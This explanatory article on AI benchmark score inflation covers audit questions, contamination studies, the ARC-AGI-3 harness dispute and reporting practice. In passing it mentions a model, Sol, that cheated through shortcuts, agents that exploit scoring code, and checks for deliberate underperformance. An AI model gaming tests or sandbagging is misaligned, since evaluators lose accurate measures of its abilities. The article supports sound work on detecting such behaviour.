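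Suitable separate audit tests are often unavailable, and pupils may not try as hard on them when the result doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose putting audit questions inside the high-stakes test. Some would cover neglected content, and others would present familiar content in an unfamiliar style. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* describes the first three trials, on mathematics tests where researchers had already documented score inflation. The audit questions often worked as expected, despite strong biases that made inflation harder to detect.

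Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, calls it a fallacy that important tests cause score inflation. That dispute is about schools, and a tester can use the audit method without taking a side in it.

A tester can audit an elicitation method by running the old and new setups on both the benchmark and fresh questions that test the same capability but were not used in tuning. Here are invented scores in percent.

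| Setup | Benchmark | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 60 | 57 |
| New elicitation method | 75 | 62 |
| Gain | 15 | 5 |

The fresh questions are slightly harder, but this doesn't matter much because the tester compares gains, not scores. The new method added 15 points on the benchmark and 5 on the fresh questions, so about 10 points of the gain appear to be specific to the benchmark. Estimating this difference precisely takes many questions. If the four scores are treated as independent, its standard error is 6.7 points with 200 questions in each set and 3.0 with 1,000. Running both setups on the same questions should reduce the error further.

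Two studies from September 2026 apply this logic to language models, although they look for an advantage from training rather than from a prompt or scaffold. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares models' scores on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after adjustment for difficulty. Models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage.

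Comparing scores on leaked questions and their paraphrases misses much of the effect of the leak. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on 100 leaked questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two would find an advantage of only 6 points and miss about three quarters of the effect, though the uncertainty range for that share runs from half to all.

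Opoku and Banahene also audited five open models that they had not contaminated, using 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. The models did not score clearly higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases. Because paraphrase audits miss much contamination, this is weak evidence that the models had never trained on the questions.

Entirely new questions are a stronger check. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, for which researchers wrote new problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, and others scored about the same on both sets. But new questions can't expose an agent that exploits the scoring code if the same code scores the new tasks. An audit of an agent should therefore also change how the work is checked, for example by having people inspect a sample of the results.

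### When everyone fits the benchmark equally

If all developers and testers fitted a benchmark to the same degree, every score would be too high by a similar amount, but the order of the models might still be right. Xiao and Cheng's main results are consistent with this. They ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. With newly generated questions, the correlation was 0.972.

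Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both the paraphrases and the new questions. The method could detect a model with an inflated rank. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, one fell 17 places after the switch to paraphrases.

The study supports its title's claim about rankings better than its claim about inflated scores. Xiao and Cheng measured each public model's advantage relative to the other models, so they could not detect an advantage that all the models shared. Their results would look much the same if the models had hardly trained on the questions. The models are also fairly old, and their wide range of ability may have inflated the agreement, as with train-before-test. On HellaSwag, the correlation with newly generated questions was only 0.862.

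Even if fitting raises every model's score equally and preserves their ranking, it undermines other uses of the scores. If 15 points of a model's 85 percent score come from fitting, we can't expect it to solve 85 percent of similar tasks elsewhere. Comparisons with human experts also become misleading, because the experts haven't been tuned to the benchmark. If fitting increases every year, it distorts trends in scores, as improvements in elicitation methods do.

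Equal opportunity to fit a benchmark doesn't guarantee equal gains either. Sol cheated more than other public models in the same scaffold, so counting its shortcuts as successes would have raised its score more than theirs. The ranking is more likely to stay the same when all models reach the same ceiling on only part of the benchmark. In the invented election, if A and B both trained on the first dataset and scored 100, that dataset would no longer separate them, but A would still lead on the other four. Its average lead would shrink from 4 points to 3.2.

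Inflation shared by all models is hard to measure, because lower scores on fresh questions may only mean that those questions are harder. On HellaSwag, even models without known contamination scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases. Koretz and Béguin propose giving audit questions alongside the ordinary ones, starting in the test's first year, before anyone has had time to prepare. An AI benchmark's designers could likewise write two sets of questions, test existing models on both to establish their relative difficulty, and publish only one. If later models did much better on the published set, the likely explanation would be fitting to the benchmark.

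However, designers must guess in advance which features of the test people will exploit. Koretz and Béguin note that audit questions added later can target known tricks, but then there is no clean baseline for measuring total inflation. Such questions can still show whether some schools' scores are more inflated than others, and benchmark designers could use them to compare inflation across models or elicitation methods.

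## How evaluation designers respond

Audit questions can reveal inflated scores, but a tester still has to choose a prompt, a scaffold and a budget before running a test. Guidance from 2026 bases that choice on the conclusion the tester wants to draw. Designers have also changed which scaffolds they allow, retested old models, asked for fuller reports and replaced tests that were no longer useful, though each of these measures has drawbacks.

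### Stating the claim before the test

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI divides the claims that testers make into three kinds and recommends a different setup for each.

| Claim | Recommended setup | What to report besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Why this setup is a fair stand-in for the capability claimed |
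| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B | The same tasks, marking and budget, with one shared scaffold or a fixed set | The shared setup and its known limitations |
| Safeguard testing: the protections hold against a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards in place, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |

OpenAI's scheme limits what a company can conclude from a favourable setup. Suppose the company spends a month building a scaffold for its own model and gives a rival's model a different one. It can publish both scores, but under the scheme it should label the result a comparison of systems, because readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

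More elicitation doesn't always improve a safeguard test. A tester who tries only simple prompts may miss an attack that an expert would find, while one who uses far more resources than any likely attacker could will exaggerate the danger. The result depends on what the tester assumes about who the attackers are and what resources they have.

OpenAI leaves open how to choose a scaffold for testing a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people. A scaffold that lets a model work longer may also change how it misbehaves, so the best setup for measuring a capability could distort a test of behaviour.

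The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly wants marking to be comparable in automated question-and-answer tests, but lets prompts and settings vary with the test's purpose. Running the same marking code on every model isn't enough to make the marking comparable. In experiments by Sadjoli and colleagues, one program marked all the models' answers but rejected correct ones from a model that added a closing remark.

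The Network recommends checking automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. The sample should include answers from every model, since a fault may affect only one of them. Any correction should also apply to every model, unlike the HAL team's corrections on CORE-Bench Hard.

The Network's principles for designing a test are comparability, external validity and cost control. They draw on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Controlling costs can conflict with strong elicitation, and the Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

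NIST AI 800-2 has influenced other guidance while still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026 and described its practices as voluntary. The Network's July guide still linked to that draft. The NIST centre responsible for the draft has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft from the centre. "Uplift" is how much an AI system helps a person do beyond what they could already do.

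### One shared setup for ARC-AGI-3

Anyone comparing models must choose among one shared scaffold, a fixed set of scaffolds, and the best scaffold for each model. The designers of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 began with a single shared setup in March 2026 and by September were publishing results from two.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs, and is roughly

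(h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the number taken by a typical person who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent for the level. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games. To save money, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions. This loses little, since a model that finished at that point would get only 4 percent for the level.

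On the official leaderboard, every model received the same 40-word prompt and no tools. The foundation called this testing without a harness, although some software still had to pass the moves back and forth. The foundation wanted to know how well a model handles a problem nobody has prepared it for, like a person who arrives at the test centre without having heard of the games.

The foundation also had evidence that custom scaffolds could mislead. It had hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tried these on the full public set. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. This shows that the model could play through the official interface when given the right strategy, but that the strategy didn't carry over to the other game. At release, no leading model scored above 0.5 percent on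 the official leaderboard.

### OpenAI's objection

In July, OpenAI objected that the shared setup was lowering its models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest entries.

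OpenAI reran the public games with two features of its own API, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises a long record. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, as it is in ChatGPT and Codex. It therefore argues that tests with these settings are a better guide to how its models perform in real use.

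Some coverage compared Sol's 38.3 percent with the 30.2 percent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored on the official leaderboard. The two scores are not comparable, because Opus 5 played a different set of games, which the foundation keeps private, and used the official setup. Sol's official score was 7.8 percent.

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, partly accepted OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would still exclude scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings open to all of an API's users. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make the comparison uneven, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

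This distinction fits the foundation's original objection to people putting their own knowledge of the games into a scaffold, since neither of OpenAI's two features contains any. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether the foundation had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features already present in Anthropic's interface. If it did, the shared setup did not meet its own standard of treating the companies equally.

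### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the non-public games at each level of reasoning effort. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

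| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

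The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the best from each setup and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at "low". The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every level, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

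Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and it is unclear why. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary. That is a reason for caution about the exact numbers in the Standard column. But the adapter led by a wide margin in all six rows, which is hard to attribute to chance.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies on equal terms, and the adapter score to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It now plans to report both with clear labels. In OpenAI's terms, the Standard harness supports a controlled comparison. The adapter is closer to strong elicitation, although ARC Prize also tried Astra in a more powerful scaffold that let it write and run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes and predict patrols'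 movements. ARC Prize considers this the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

People mostly argued in September about what the 99.9 percent score meant. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used it to support a claim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life.

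The adapter score is the better evidence on the narrower question of whether Astra can solve these games. Astra solved nearly all of them using general features that any developer can switch on, so the 62.7 percent mainly measures how much it loses without them. The score also exceeds the 48 percent that OpenAI estimated, from the official records, the average human tester would get on the public games. When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of ten testers finished each one.

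Neither score is enough to rank models. Astra scores about 32 points higher than Claude Opus 5 on the Standard harness, but that lead may depend on the restricted interface. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a scaffold built by Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims 99.95 percent for the same model. Strands presumably used the public games, since outsiders can't access the others, and the foundation has shown that a scaffold can score 100 percent on the public games just by replaying recorded human moves. Still, if such results held up on unseen games, the benchmark would no longer separate the two models under strong elicitation.

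### When a developer supplies the shared scaffold

OpenAI suggests its own command-line tool, Codex CLI, as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. This could give OpenAI an advantage, since its own models are among those being tested. It can train them to use Codex's tools and instructions, while a rival's model may encounter these for the first time during the evaluation. Later changes to Codex could also unintentionally favour OpenAI's newest model.

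Codex CLI is open source, so rivals can inspect it, propose changes or keep using a particular version. The evidence that a developer's scaffold helps its own models is also mixed. METR found no significant advantage for GPT-5 in Codex, but GPT-5.5 did better in Codex than in Terminal-Bench's own scaffold. Neither comparison measures how much rivals' models gain or lose in Codex. A fair test would be to run several companies' models in both Codex and an independent scaffold, and see whether OpenAI's models gain more from Codex than the others do.

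A scaffold can be independent and still be unfair. No developer under test wrote ARC-AGI-3's official setup, but it discarded something that OpenAI's models relied on. An independent body's main advantage is that it has no product to promote when it decides whether to change the rules in response to such a problem.

Testing models with a fixed set of scaffolds makes the results depend less on any one scaffold, as the reliability calculations for agents suggest. But testers then need a rule for combining the scores, and if they pick it after seeing the results, they can choose which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 50 percent in one scaffold and 90 in another, while model B scores 75 and 78. B leads by 76.5 to 70 on average, but A leads by 90 to 78 if only each model's best score counts. The best score is suitable for a buyer who can choose the scaffold; otherwise, the average is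 more suitable.

### Retesting older models

Changing the scaffold also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. The difference is about 92 points, but Astra used the Provider Adapter harness and Sol used the Standard one. When both use the Standard harness, the difference is about 55 points.

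Sol's closest result to an adapter score is the 38.3 percent that OpenAI obtained with similar settings on the public games. Compared with that score, Astra improved by about 62 points. This is only a rough check because the two sets of games differ, but both estimates suggest a large gain that is well short of 92 points.

The best way to avoid the problem is to run old models in the new setup. OpenAI cites METR's retesting for Time Horizon 1.1 as a good example. METR also keeps the earlier series, Time Horizon 1.0, separate on its website, so readers can see which version produced a number and won't mistake a change of version for progress.

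Retesting old models leaves evaluators less time to test new ones. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model, and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, including the time to repair broken tasks, restart failed runs and check for cheating. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every notable release. In early September 2026, its website still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon. Nobody can retest a closed model after its developer withdraws it.

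Some corrections don't require new runs. METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs for the task. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularization, which stops the curve from following the data too closely. A tester who has stored the original results can correct this kind of error for every model at once. A new scaffold or new tasks would change the results, so they would require new runs.

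Testers who can't rerun every old model can retest a few and estimate the rest. Suppose three of ten old models gain 8, 10 and 12 points from the new setup. Adding the average, 10 points, to the other seven would make the chart roughly consistent. But this assumes every model gains the same amount, and any of the seven might have gained 2 points or 20. The estimates could support a broad trend, but not a ranking of models with similar scores.

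The International Network recommends numbering versions of the evaluation itself and assigning a new major number when the design changes significantly. This takes much less work than retesting. Readers can see from the version numbers when two scores shouldn't be compared, but not what the older model would have scored on the new version.

### Reporting the setup

Readers can't tell which claim a score supports unless testers describe how they obtained it. Two reviews, one by Gringras and Salahshoor and the other by McFadyen and colleagues, found that few testers do this fully.

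When testing agents, OpenAI asks testers to state the claim they are testing and describe the tasks in enough detail to show which skills the tasks require. Testers should also report the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and scaffold, any safeguards, and the budget, including the number of attempts and the cost. They should explain how they elicited the capability and how they checked for problems that could distort the score, such as cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

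The International Network recommends more detailed records, including which company hosted the model, which version of the evaluation code testers ran, the full logs, and the settings they tried and rejected. Knowing the rejected settings helps a reader judge how much luck may have raised a score, since the best score from 20 prompts is weaker evidence than a score from one prompt chosen in advance.

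According to the Network, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets standards for model evaluations, in Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter. Evaluations must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result isn't a product of mistakes in the test. Nobody can reproduce an agent's score without knowing the scaffold and budget, so the reproducibility requirement seems to call for much of the same information.

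ARC Prize routinely makes some of this information public. It publishes its testing code, including a file for each model that lists the reasoning levels and token limits, and replays that show an agent's moves in individual games. However, its practice doesn't always match its policy, which caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All twelve published Astra runs cost more than that.

A report can also change after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found changes to five results. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the FrontierMath benchmark went from 87.8 percent to 78, and then to 83. Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, and the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. The draft OpenAI gave journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, which matches the adapter result at maximum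 effort. The final version seems to have used the slightly better result at high effort.

The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, which is that the model version, scaffold and marking often keep changing until the last hours before a release. He suggests that companies be required to say what changed whenever they revise a published score. This would let readers judge each revision without guessing the company's motives.

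Preregistration would deal with the problem earlier. The Network describes it as writing down and approving the experiments, along with a draft of the report, before testers start working on the model. Strong elicitation makes this harder, because testers discover useful methods as they go. But they could still set the tasks, scoring, budget and search procedure in advance, and leave only the prompt or scaffold open to change.

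Full disclosure has drawbacks. A detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous skill could help attackers, and OpenAI's recommendations make an exception for security and confidentiality. Publishing a successful scaffold helps other testers close the elicitation gap, but it also lets developers prepare their next models for that particular setup.

### Replacing or repairing a test

A benchmark that no longer separates the best models may be saturated, or it may contain faulty tasks. Both problems can produce similar scores. Saturation calls for harder tasks or a tighter limit on the setup, while faulty tasks need repair or removal.

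Suppose 8 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible because of missing files. A model that solves all the others has saturated the benchmark, even though its score of 92 percent seems to leave room for improvement. Developers who chase the last 8 points are wasting their time. If a later model scores 95 percent, the extra 3 points must come from cheating or bad marking. Evaluation designers can therefore have as much reason to inspect the tasks after an unexpectedly high score as after an unexpectedly low one.

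Besides impossible tasks, OpenAI lists wrong reference answers, ambiguous instructions, unreliable services and marking that depends on unstated requirements. Some test environments contain the solution, for example in a hidden file or in the history of the software that the agent has to repair. OpenAI considers such faults common enough that testers should check for them routinely. After fixing a fault, testers need to retest the models, because the fault may have lowered some models' scores more than others', as happened on Terminal-Bench.

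Designers can catch many faults before release. ARC Prize recruited ten members of the public to test each game in ARC-AGI-3 and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them could finish it. It also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, for up to a million steps, to check that nobody could win the harder levels by luck. At the rates it paid testers, ten attempts at one game cost about $130 plus small bonuses, much less than an Astra run. Human testing would be far more expensive for research-level mathematics, where few people can solve the problems or confirm the answers.

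Even a sound benchmark can saturate quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score in a shared minimal setup rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort level, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model. OpenAI also reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set, and says Astra has saturated it.

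ARC Prize could keep ranking models with the Standard harness, where scores still vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute does something similar when it limits tokens on its cyber tasks. This preserves a useful comparison for a time, but the ranking increasingly reflects how well models perform under a restriction that their users don't face. ARC Prize also plans to release a new version of its benchmark about once a year. That keeps the tasks new, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly.

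New tasks also limit the damage when developers train on old ones. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC tasks assign to each number, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC tasks, and suggests that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

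For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private. Half of the private games form a semi-private set for testing models through companies' APIs, which carries some risk of a leak. The foundation requires the companies not to retain the data, and it monitors the gap between scores on the public and semi-private games. If the gap narrows, the private games may have leaked. But the gap also disappears when a model gets nearly everything right on both sets, so it no longer indicates a leak once the benchmark is saturated.

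Using the gap also requires knowing which set is harder, and the foundation's documents contradict each other on this. The paper says the foundation made the public games easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the leaderboard, which fits the paper better.

Governments are commissioning private tests too. FedScoop reports that Scale AI worked with the NIST centre on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says keeping the questions from developers was essential because models overfit to widely distributed tests. The best models answered about 67 percent correctly, so the test can still measure improvement.

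Keeping a benchmark private makes faulty questions harder to find, however. Outsiders can't examine the questions and report wrong answers, as they can with a public benchmark, so they have to trust the owner's checks. A designer could release each set of questions when retiring it. Researchers could then find the errors and recalculate old scores from the models' stored answers, without giving developers any help on the replacement test.
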